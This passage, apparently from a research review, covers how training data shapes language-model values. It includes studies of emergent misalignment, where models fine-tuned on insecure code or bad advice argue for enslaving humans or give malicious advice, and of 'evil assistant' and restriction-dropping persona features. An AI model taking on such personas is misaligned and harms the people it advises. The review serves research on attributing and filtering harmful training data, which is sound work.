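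The advantage had almost disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training on other subjects, when the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, found that the kind of later training matters. Their model scored 60.2% after training on compassion documents. Further training on general helpfulness examples reduced this to 35.7%, while further training on programming produced a score of 65.2%, which was not a significant change. The helpfulness examples may have damaged the model more generally, because it also did worse on control questions about things that can't feel.

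Models normally train on Wikipedia before they are trained as assistants. The Wikipedia study measured its effect in a model that had not yet had this assistant training, so the effect may be much weaker in a finished assistant.

### Tracing values through post-training

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, a series of fine-tuning stages. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) follows the values of one model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, through these stages. Olmo's developers have published its training data and a copy of the model from each stage.

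The test consists of 43,960 requests, each of which forces a choice between two of 265 values, such as "luxury" or "trauma responsiveness". A judge model rates how strongly Olmo's response favours each value. The researchers then give every value *a* a score *s*, chosen so that this formula fits the results as well as possible:

probability that *a* beats *b* = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*_b − *s*_a))

Values related to safety rose when Olmo learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They fell again during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. The fall during DPO is an exception to the pattern reported in *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which found that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's values and that preference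 training usually changes them little.

Many of the changes across the 265 values came from a change in how often the model refused. For some values, the answers rated most favourable were refusals, so a model that refuses less will appear to care less about all of those values. When the researchers wrote a second version of the test without refusals, the changes were still related to how often each value had involved refusal in the original test, but less strongly.

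They also tried to predict the changes before training. For each training example, they calculated a direction in which it would push the model's internal activations, then measured how well this direction matched the direction for each value:

predicted change in a value = average over all examples of (example's direction · value's direction)

For DPO, an example's direction is the difference between the activations for the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers compared the predicted and actual changes only by rank. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short version of the work, Sun, Conmy and Engels report a rank correlation of 0.741 for Olmo's DPO stage. They add that most of the change was the model becoming less likely to refuse, and that the method was probably detecting only this.

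It is harder to predict how training a model on one value will change its others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on single values and measured how their other values changed. The best activation-based methods predicted these changes with a correlation of 0.45. Comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05, so values with similar descriptions need not change together.

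The Olmo study's predictions were also sometimes wrong. In one dataset, the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, but training on it made Olmo less safe. The chosen answers were less safe than what Olmo would have written, which the method had not taken into account. The method also can't predict how large a change will be. The researchers call their results on prediction "somewhat inconclusive".

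### Why the top-ranked document is not the whole explanation

After DPO, Olmo sometimes encouraged users' psychotic beliefs. The researchers ranked the training examples by their influence on this behaviour. The top example favoured going along with a request, and the bottom one favoured refusing. Attribution doesn't explain why the first kind prevailed, and some document will rank first for any behaviour. The same caution applies to the ten most influential Wikipedia edits.

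Using only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions to using all of it, which suggests that its effect came from many examples. Some examples could still matter more than others, because a small sample can estimate an average well even when a few items have unusual effects. Opposing examples did matter, since Olmo became safer when the researchers fine-tuned it on only the safer half of a set of conversations than when they used the full set.

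A minority of training documents may have disproportionately little influence on a model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100%. On reworded versions of the same questions, the models favoured the majority more strongly than the training data did, though this exaggeration was much weaker when they reasoned before answering. On new questions, the models shifted in the same direction but less far.

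Whether balanced data could undo a learned preference depended on the training method. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on about equal numbers of answers from each group returned Llama 3.1 8B to neutral, however one-sided it had been. With DPO, an equal mixture left the model's preference nearly unchanged, and undoing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing answers.

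## Fine-tuning examples with unequal effects on a model's values

The animal-welfare documents were meant to improve a model's values, but fine-tuning can also make those values worse. It can cause emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that narrow bad examples in a prompt can also produce. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. The model began to argue for enslaving humans and to give malicious advice unrelated to programming. Other researchers later got similar results by fine-tuning models on subtly harmful medical, legal and financial advice.

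One explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training data, and the bad examples strengthen a harmful one. The fine-tuning datasets usually contain thousands of examples, and researchers have begun to ask which of them cause the harm.

Researchers measure the damage by asking the fine-tuned model open-ended questions, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil or what to do about an annoying husband, and having a judge model score the answers. Some studies report the share of answers that score below a cut-off for alignment, and others report an average score for a trait such as "evil". These scores don't measure how the model judges moral dilemmas. A model could give reckless advice about burning oil and still say that skipping a friend's wedding for work is wrong.

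### Attributing a trait instead of an answer

An influence function normally scores training examples by their effect on one test answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that this favours examples with similar wording. An example can score highly just by making the answer's incidental words easier to predict, as with the justification of a verdict.

In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws. To see what kinds of training example mattered, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic or style. With the standard influence function, the top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

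Concept Influence replaces the probability of the answer with a measure of the trait. Earlier research had found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If **v** is such a direction and **a**(*x*) stands for the activations in one layer when the model processes a text *x*, the quantity of interest becomes:

φ = **v** · **a**(*x*)

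The dot works like the ᵀ in the influence formula, so φ is high when the activations point strongly in the trait's direction. The rest of the influence formula stays the same:

change in φ when *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇(**v** · **a**(*x*))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

For the revenge answer, the top features now concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The answer's wording can still affect the result, because the calculation needs a text *x* and different texts depend on the model's parameters in different ways. But an example no longer gains influence just by making a phrase like "privacy concerns" more likely.

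### Faster approximations

Concept Influence is as slow as the standard method because both need a gradient for every training example. Kowal and colleagues show that two much simpler methods roughly approximate it. The approximation ignores the curvature, H, and then how the parameters connect the test text to the training example. This leaves only the match between **v** and the direction in which the example pushes the activations.

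To estimate how far a training example will push a model towards a trait, the Projection Difference method compares the training answer with the answer the model would have given by itself. The Vector Filter uses only the training answer, checking whether its activations point towards the trait.

| Method | Score for a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Full formula, with the loss on a test answer | 1,161 seconds |
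| Concept Influence | Full formula, with **v** · **a**(*x*) | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | **v** · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer) | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | **v** · (activations for the training answer) | 57 seconds |

The Vector Filter is about 20 times faster than the influence function but, unlike Projection Difference, it doesn't account for whether an example would teach the model anything new. If the model already flatters its users, a flattering training answer gets a high score but changes the model little.

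### Removing the most and least influential data

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was benign. They ranked the examples by influence, removed those at the top or bottom, fine-tuned the model again on the rest, and had a judge score how evil its answers were from 0 to 100.

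Removing the most influential examples clearly lowered the score in every case, and Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on a small influential subset could make the model worse than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected subset.

This tenfold difference doesn't show that some bad examples are worse than others. Half of the full dataset was benign, so any method that picks out the bad half produces a set with a higher proportion of bad examples. A score of 10 out of 100 is also low.

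The ranking of the methods changed with the trait and the data. For sycophancy, Projection Difference did best on the opinions and the medical advice, perhaps because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic. In a test on real conversations between people and a volunteer-written assistant, the Vector Filter did best. Fine-tuning on all the conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. Kowal and colleagues recommend the fast methods when the training data resemble the test questions, and the slower ones when they differ greatly, as they do in emergent misalignment.

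Influence functions did worse in a similar experiment. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model.

| How they chose what to remove | Reckless examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
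|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similar changes in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model that read each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Having a language model read the examples worked best, as expected when half the data is openly reckless. In the two middle rows, EK-FAC removed 191 more reckless examples than the activation method, but the model retrained after EK-FAC filtering gave twice as many misaligned answers. The reckless examples EK-FAC left in may have been especially harmful, although random variation between training runs could also have contributed.

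### Bad advice of unequal strength

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on three datasets of wrong advice about cars, careers and education, using 5,900 examples at a time. Every training example was bad, so a ranking of the examples could not succeed just by separating bad from good. They asked the model 44 questions, ten times each. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 9, and answers scoring below 3 counted as misaligned.

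Their influence scores compared better and worse answers to the same question. This avoids rewarding training examples that merely teach a model to give advice, much as comparing "wrong" with "acceptable" does for a verdict. They also repeated each removal experiment 12 times with different random starting points and data orders. These were the results for career advice:

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
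|---|---|
| All examples | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | about 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Removing the weaker examples of bad advice made the model worse, apparently because they had diluted the stronger ones. The weaker examples were still harmful, since a model trained only on them also became misaligned. Similarly, adding a score of 0.5 raises an average of 0.2 but lowers an average of 0.8.

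The differences were larger when the researchers trained on only a small part of the data. One selection of 5% of the examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another 5% produced only 20%. When they divided the data into ten equal groups by influence, the top group gave a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the bottom group about 20 points lower. The rate fell fairly steadily across the groups in between, so the influence scores helped predict the effects of ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

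Removing the strongest fifth made much less difference because the model could learn nearly the same thing from the other four fifths. Removing that fifth's 1,180 examples lowered the rate by 5 points, or about 0.004 points per example. With 440 answers per model, one misaligned answer changes the rate by 0.23 points. A few examples could still have much stronger effects than the average, but Paulo and colleagues measured only the effects of sets. They did not retrain without single examples, which would have taken a lot of compute.

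The smallest effective set was the top 1%, or 59 examples. A single pass through them caused little misalignment. But when the researchers repeated them until the model had received about as much training as with the full dataset, its misalignment rate came close to the rate that dataset produced. Repeating the bottom 1% in the same way barely raised the misalignment rate.

### What the strongest examples had in common

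Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing by influence did. Ratings from WildGuard, a program that detects harmful text, did not fully explain the influence ranking either. Removing the examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect.

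The ten most influential career examples confidently give absurd advice. One tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to lead scientific research at NASA. Another tells a jobseeker to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Six of the ten contain "only", "solely" or "exclusively", as in the advice to rely solely on a spellchecker to become a copywriter. None of the ten least influential examples contains any of these words. Their advice is more unhelpful than dangerous, such as recommending a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

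Influence may partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the weakest fifth of examples gave bad advice on the training subject just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. Weak examples may therefore cause less misalignment elsewhere because models learn less from them in general.

In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) provide further evidence about confident wording. They measured which words and word fragments in answers giving bad medical advice became much more likely after fine-tuning. In Llama, few of these were medical terms, while words such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe", "only" and "solely" were common. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same text but kept it from learning to predict the 40% of word fragments that scored highest on this measure. The model gave misaligned answers 0.4%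 of the time, compared with 8.6% after normal fine-tuning and 8.0% when they excluded a random 40%.

The highest-scoring fragments were also the hardest for the model to predict, so excluding them removed more of the training than excluding a random 40% did. The same intervention worked in Qwen, but the confident words ranked high there largely because they were rare. Masud and Parvez trained each version only once and call the study preliminary. However, the difference between the models agrees with the results for the matched passages about animals, where confident wording also mattered more for one model than for the other.

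### Different models, different rankings

All the models that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned when trained on the same data, but the examples that affected them most differed between models. For car advice, different models' rankings of the examples by effect usually correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. For careers and education, some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only a small part of the disagreement.

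Retraining confirmed this. Removing examples according to another model's ranking worked to some extent, but using a model's own ranking generally worked better. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families. Training settings can matter too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that claims about which data cause the most misalignment often overlook simple settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

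Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found similar differences with program code. They compared how closely the gradients of insecure and secure code matched those of a misaligned model's harmful answers. In a misaligned Mistral model, a random insecure example matched better than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a misaligned Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, where 50% would be chance. When they used the Qwen model to analyse Mistral's harmful answers, it dropped to 24.7%, so secure code usually looked more responsible for those answers.

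Some rankings of training examples do carry over from one model to another. Reddy and colleagues also used gradients from a Qwen model to choose which fifth of a large general fine-tuning dataset to remove, and models from three families became harder to attack when trained on the rest. For a small Llama model, the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 38% to 30%. The researchers suggest that the link between insecure code and, for example, a wish to rule humans is less direct and so depends more on the model.

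A moral case bank might have the same problem. A developer who removes the most harmful cases for one model can't assume that the remaining cases are the safest for the next model.

### Tracing a harmful persona to web pages

The bad advice in these experiments came from language models. In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues asked whether ordinary human writing could also cause emergent misalignment. They first looked for features that became more active when four open models learned from harmful advice. They found features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to make a chatbot drop its restrictions, among others.

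The researchers then switched on single features in models fine-tuned on good advice. In Gemma 3 27B, switching on a feature that responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on harmful advice had reached at most 35%. Because the features worked in models that had never been fine-tuned on harmful advice, the researchers concluded that the features date from earlier training.

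To find what kind of text might have produced the features, they ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated them. The top pages included fan descriptions of villains, accounts of abuse and control, and sarcastic posts about politics. Fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 pages for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases.

But this did not make the models behave like villains, and many of their answers just resembled web text. Vetter and colleagues therefore converted pages for three of the features into dialogues. One language model wrote a question to fit each page, and another removed website clutter while keeping the page's content and tone. For comparison, a model also wrote new questions and answers using the same pages only as inspiration. The table shows the results with 1,000 pairs and the highest learning rate. An answer counts as misaligned only if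 it is also coherent.

| Model | Training pairs | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Reformatted web pages | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Synthetic pairs from the same pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reformatted web pages | 2.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Synthetic pairs from the same pages | 6.3% | 16.3% |

Lower learning rates usually reduced the incoherence caused by the reformatted pages, but almost no misalignment remained. The synthetic pairs caused misalignment even when another model's feature had selected the pages they were based on. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% misalignment with pairs based on Gemma 3's pages, compared with 7.1% with pairs based on its own.

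The content of the selected pages explains only part of this effect, because synthetic pairs based on random web pages still made 4.0% of Gemma 3's answers and 3.8% of Gemma 2's misaligned. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the selected content contributed the larger share. At this learning rate, that is true for Gemma 3, where the selected content added 6.4 percentage points, but not for Gemma 2, where it added only 2.5.

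### When is a document the source of a value?

Suppose the page that most strongly activates Gemma's "evil assistant" feature is a fan's description of a comic-book tyrant. Its top ranking shows that the page and the model's bad behaviour involve the same feature, but does not establish that the page is a source of the behaviour. The page may not have been in the training data at all. Google has not published Gemma's data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a public collection that probably resembles it.

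To show that such pages taught the model its villainous side, the researchers would have had to train a model without them, which they could not afford. The failed fine-tuning doesn't settle the question, because a story about a tyrant may help a new model learn what tyrants are like, while a finished chatbot trained on the story again learns mainly to write stories.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning connects an existing character to the role of assistant rather than creating a new one. On this view, the web pages may have supplied the character, and the synthetic pairs taught the model to use it when answering questions. Removing either could prevent the behaviour, so naming one document as the source would be misleading. We can't tell from the experiment whether the pairs worked because they were proper questions and answers or because a language model had worded them.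 Testing human-written answers with the same content would help to separate these explanations.

The story of the brother's wedding might likewise teach a model that people resent absent relatives without teaching it to condemn them when a user asks for a verdict. A later set of short verdicts on unrelated subjects could teach it to do that. An attribution method might then rank the story first, even though the story alone would not have produced the verdict.

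Some values may have no identifiable source in the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned an Olmo model on about 25,000 ordinary examples and examined broad tendencies, such as leaning liberal, presenting both sides or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each tendency, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods ranked as most responsible. This generally reduced the tendency no more than removing random examples did, except in the case of refusing harmful requests.

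A model fine-tuned only on programming problems also leaned liberal and presented both sides. Rosser and Lee think that Olmo had already learned these habits as part of an assistant's character, and that almost any assistant-like training brings them out. Their fine-tuned model was a rough approximation of the real one and gave usable answers only about half the time, so some of the measured changes may reflect its ability to answer at all. But the result held even for bold formatting, a habit that is easy to find in the data. When they deleted all of it from the training examples, the model used bold text in just as many answers as before.

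## When one unrepresentative case decides the verdict

An unrepresentative case causes trouble when the verdict depends on it, for example because it is the closest match or breaks a tie. It does little harm when many ordinary cases surround it.

### How a case becomes unrepresentative

The simplest cause is a wrong label. A crowdworker misreads the story or clicks the wrong button, and the bank stores a verdict that the worker wouldn't defend. Having a second person judge the same story will usually expose the mistake.

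A contested case is harder to spot. If half of all people think a man may miss his brother's wedding to work a shift, "wrong" and "acceptable" are equally fair labels, but many example banks store only one. A second person may give the other verdict, but that wouldn't show that either was a mistake.

A different problem arises when a bank has too few cases on a subject. It might contain hundreds of stories about weddings but only one about reading a dead parent's diary, so every question about such a diary depends on that one story. The story's verdict may be ordinary, but the bank has no comparable cases to check it against.

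A case can also be typical of the place it came from but unusual in the place where a program applies it. Suppose people in one city judged a guest rude for arriving an hour late for dinner. In a place where hosts expect guests to be late, few people would agree. Collecting more votes in the first city would make the label a more accurate record of opinion there, but no more suitable for the other place.

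### A unanimous vote from a divided public

Suppose 100 people voted on each of seven similar stories, each vote split 51 to 49 in favour of "wrong", and the bank keeps only the majority label. A program that retrieves all seven stories counts 7 to 0 for "wrong", although the individual votes were 357 for "wrong" and 343 for "acceptable". Two voters changing sides would have reversed any one of the labels. The program would get the same count if almost every voter had chosen "wrong".

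Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) write in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that research on AITA has often reduced each dilemma to a single label. They instead kept every human judgement on 1,618 dilemmas, an average of 32 per dilemma. They asked ten language models, all now outdated, for the same number of judgements on each dilemma, and compared the share of "acceptable" judgements from people with the share from each model.

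The models came close to the human shares when people nearly all agreed, but the GPT models missed by about 34 percentage points on average when people were evenly divided. If exactly half the voters said a dilemma's action was "acceptable", a miss of that size means the model said so 84% or 16% of the time. Even the best models often settled on one verdict in these cases, usually "acceptable". *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in decisions about who should receive a scarce resource, where models can seem to agree with people in clear cases but differ sharply in contested ones. A language model is therefore unlikely to recover the disagreement that a majority label leaves out.

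### Where verdicts flip most easily

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested which verdicts are easiest to change. They gave 2,939 AITA dilemmas to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, which are also outdated now. Each model judged every dilemma three times, and its most common answer served as the baseline. Another model then rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways meant to preserve the conflict. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all 100 preserved it. The four models also judged the rewrites, producing about 129,000 more verdicts.

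The researchers also left some dilemmas unedited and changed the instructions instead.

| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Minor edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Added sentence meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Same story in a different narrative voice | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
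| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

In the last row, the models gave free-form advice and another model inferred the verdict from it, so some of those flips may be cases where the second model misread the advice. The models contradicted themselves on 8.3% of the unedited dilemmas over three runs, so the minor edits may have had hardly any effect. However, 8.3% overstates how many flips to expect by chance in a single comparison, because three runs have more chances to disagree.

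In one dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed no one. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three models now blamed him, although the events were the same.

Verdicts that blamed no one flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with 50.6% for those that blamed everyone, 29.8% for those that blamed the narrator and 8.9% for those that blamed the other party. These figures can't all be plain averages over the rewrites. The models blamed the other party in 55.6% of baseline verdicts, so the four rates imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva report 12.4%. Elsewhere they give a flip rate of 30.2%, rather than 54.0%, for verdicts that blame no one. Verdicts that blame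 everyone or no one are probably less stable than those that blame one side, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

They also measured how undecided each model was by asking it about 200 of the dilemmas 15 times each. From the answers they calculated the normalised entropy:

NE = −(1 / log 5) × (sum of *p* × log *p* over the five possible verdicts)

Here *p* is the share of runs that gave a particular verdict. NE is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. The predicted chance of a flip was between 15% and 25% at an NE of about 0.05, and between 35% and 55% at 0.4. The correlation between NE and flips ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across the models (the paper's abstract gives higher figures, from 0.37 to 0.71).

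Instability is therefore concentrated in borderline cases, but much of it would occur even without rewriting the text. A model that gives one verdict 65% of the time and another 35% has an NE of about 0.4. Two runs of that model on identical text will disagree about 45% of the time, so chance alone could explain the flips at that level. At an NE of 0.05, two runs on identical text would rarely disagree, so the rewrites clearly mattered there.

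The study did not include retrieved precedents. One precedent could plausibly change the verdict on the same borderline dilemmas, but a single changed answer wouldn't prove that the precedent caused the change.

### Do rare cases outweigh repeated ones?

If one of seven precedents is unusual, it might have more than a seventh of the influence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*, claim that models respond more strongly to a small amount of rare material in the prompt than to a much larger amount of repetitive material. Their evidence is thin. The article, a position paper in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, gives few numbers for the two studies it summarises, and neither study concerns moral verdicts.

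In an earlier paper, *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, some of the same researchers (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell by 23% when one piece of fake news was added to twenty accurate texts. That is a large drop from one text, but most of the quality remained, so the result doesn't show that the fake text outweighed the twenty accurate ones.

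Repetition can also sway a model's answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models preferred facts from a government or newspaper to facts from a private person or social media user, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that repetition has less effect when the texts already contradict each other. These experiments used factual questions, so it remains open whether one odd moral precedent outweighs several ordinary ones.

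### A leave-one-out check for retrieved rulings

If a program simply counts verdicts, anyone can check how much the result depends on one of them. The table shows this dependence for seven retrieved rulings.

| Original split | One majority ruling removed | One majority label reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 3 to 3, a tie | 3 to 4, the verdict changes |
| 5 to 2 | 4 to 2 | 4 to 3 |
| 6 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 2 |

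If the rulings split 4 to 3, removing any one of the four majority rulings produces a tie. If they split 6 to 1, no single removal changes the verdict, and three of the six majority labels would have to be reversed to change it. Reversing a label is a harsher test than removing a ruling because it shifts the margin by two votes instead of one.

The check can miss a divided public. Suppose opinion on each of seven stories is split 51 to 49 in the same direction, and each ruling comes from one randomly chosen person. The seven rulings will divide 4 to 3 about 55% of the time, but about 13% of the time they will divide 6 to 1 or 7 to 0 and look secure. If the bank stores majority labels instead, all seven stories get the same label and pass the check every time.

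Recounting the seven rulings can't show whether one of them decided a language model's verdict, because the model doesn't give each ruling a fixed weight. It may have relied on a single ruling and ignored the rest. Order also matters, and removing one ruling changes the positions of those after it. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that evidence had more effect on nearly all the models tested when it came later in the prompt, whereas *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found that early evidence can anchor the answer. The verdict could therefore depend on one ruling even when the rulings split 6 to 1, and it might not when they split 4 to 3. The only way to find out is to delete the ruling and have the model answer again.

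One run per deletion is not enough, because a model may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. If it does so on 10% of reruns, testing each of the seven deletions once will produce at least one false alarm about 52% of the time. Running the full prompt and the seven shortened ones 100 times each takes 800 runs, which is enough to detect a shift of about 14 percentage points when the model is almost evenly divided. Fewer runs are needed if the researcher can read the probability of each verdict directly.

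### What the remedies cost

Retrieving more precedents reduces each one's share of an equal vote. But the extra rulings resemble the question less, and retrieving more rules slightly lowered accuracy in one of the tests described earlier. If the program weights rulings by similarity, the closest one can still hold nearly all of the vote, as the brother's wedding case did. Retrieving more can't help with the dead parent's diary either, because the bank has only one such story.

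Removing near-duplicates prevents one person's opinion from counting several times, and the results on repetition suggest that this matters for language models as well as for vote counts. But similar texts are not always copies. Ten people may have judged ten nearly identical situations independently, and a program that deletes nine of them discards real agreement. It might also delete one of the two sentences about cutting off an elder's beard, even though their verdicts differ. Tracing each ruling to its original post and annotator is safer, but only possible if the bank kept those records. Schuster and colleagues instead fine-tuned models to discount repetition, which reduced the bias by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

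A program can also abstain when the vote is close. Users then get no answer when they are most likely to want one, since few people need advice about obvious wrongs. Abstention also misses many contested questions. When opinion is almost evenly split, a program that abstains only when the vote is 4 to 3 will still answer about 45% of the time.

A language model can't be relied on to decide whether it has enough information to answer. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to conflicts that nothing in the prompt could resolve. Qwen2.5 32B gave this option an average probability of 59.4%, but three OLMo-2 models gave it 1% or less.

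Showing users how the votes split gives them more information than a bare verdict or a refusal. To do this, the bank has to store individual votes, and it needs enough of them, because a 5 to 3 split is weak evidence of wider opinion. Users may also defer to the numbers, as some participants did when researchers showed them how the AITA forum had voted.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) suggests an answer "in two voices", which gives the retrieved text's answer and the model's own answer separately. The model writes down what it can recall before it sees the text, because a model that reads the text first tends to repeat it. After reading a wrong text, two models were right only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without it. A moral judgement system could likewise report the model's verdict with and without the precedents. This takes at least one extra query and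 leaves the user to deal with any disagreement between the verdicts.

The last remedy is to repeat the query with opposite examples, as in the audit that flipped the direction of each cue. If the model's verdict changes whenever the precedent's verdict does, that precedent decides the outcome. The test at least doubles the number of queries, and it can produce absurd prompts, such as a precedent whose explanation contradicts its new label. It shows only that the model depends on the case, so someone still has to judge whether the case should have that influence.

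None of these remedies reliably detects when a norm is local. Seven independent rulings from one city on late dinner guests can all agree and still be wrong for the user's city. Developers would need to record where each judgement came from and ask users which community's standards they want.

### When one precedent should decide

Relying on a single case is sometimes reasonable. If one past case matches the new one in every respect that matters, and nearly everyone agrees about it, it should outweigh four loosely related cases. Casuistry, a method in moral philosophy, works on this principle. Its practitioners start from clear cases with settled verdicts and decide a harder case by finding the one it most resembles.

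Common law courts, such as those in England and the United States, go further and sometimes follow a decision they think was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains this by distinguishing two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which a court made it give good reason to think it is correct. It has practical authority if it helps make the law what it is, so later courts must apply it even if they disagree with it.

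A crowdworker's verdict has at most theoretical authority, meaning that it is evidence about what is right, or about what people think is right, and better evidence can outweigh it. If someone shows that the verdict was a mistake, no reason remains to follow it. People usually treat their own past decisions the same way.

One argument for practical authority is consistency, since it seems unfair to treat two people differently when their situations are the same. But a court that wrongly favoured one person does better to correct the error than to repeat it. Another argument is that people rely on past decisions. This has some force for an online forum, whose members may have adjusted their posts to the moderators' earlier rulings. It has much less force for a chatbot's opinion on a friend's wedding, because nobody has made plans based on what a crowdworker thought of the warehouse worker.

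### Distinguishing a precedent

Even a binding precedent doesn't settle every later case that falls under its ruling. A court must either follow the precedent or distinguish it, which means pointing to a difference that justifies another result.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustee wrongly gives away property held in trust, and a court rules that the recipient, who paid nothing for it, must return it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it because, unlike the first recipient, she relied on the gift.

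When a court distinguishes an earlier case, its new ruling must keep all the conditions of the old one and add to them, and it must still support the earlier result. On one account of precedent, the court also can't rely on a fact that was already present in the earlier case, since that would imply that the earlier court weighed the reasons wrongly. The new fact must be a good reason for a different result.

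Suppose the brother's wedding is a binding precedent that also covers friends' weddings. A surgeon who misses a friend's wedding to perform an emergency operation can distinguish it. The emergency is a new fact and a strong reason for a different verdict, so the surgeon's absence can be acceptable while the warehouse worker's is still wrong. Someone who says "I needed the money" can't distinguish the precedent if the warehouse worker needed the money too. A wedding in June instead of May is a new fact but gives no reason for a different verdict.

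It is often unclear how broadly a precedent applies. In a well-known case, a manufacturer was liable to a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle containing a decomposing snail. The ruling might cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Judges use the earlier court's reasoning to decide which. The brother's wedding case is just as ambiguous, but its stored label, "wrong", comes with no reasoning to show how broadly it applies.

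If the brother's wedding case covers only siblings, it is an analogy for the friend's wedding and not a precedent, and courts don't have to follow analogies. Lamond's *Analogical Reasoning in the Common Law* (2014) argues that close analogies, from the same area of legal doctrine, complement precedent, and that distant ones, from other doctrines, deserve a smaller role than they often receive. By the same reasoning, a program should be more cautious about applying a verdict on a wedding to a question about a business contract than to another wedding, even if the contract question also involves a broken promise.

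### Cases or principles

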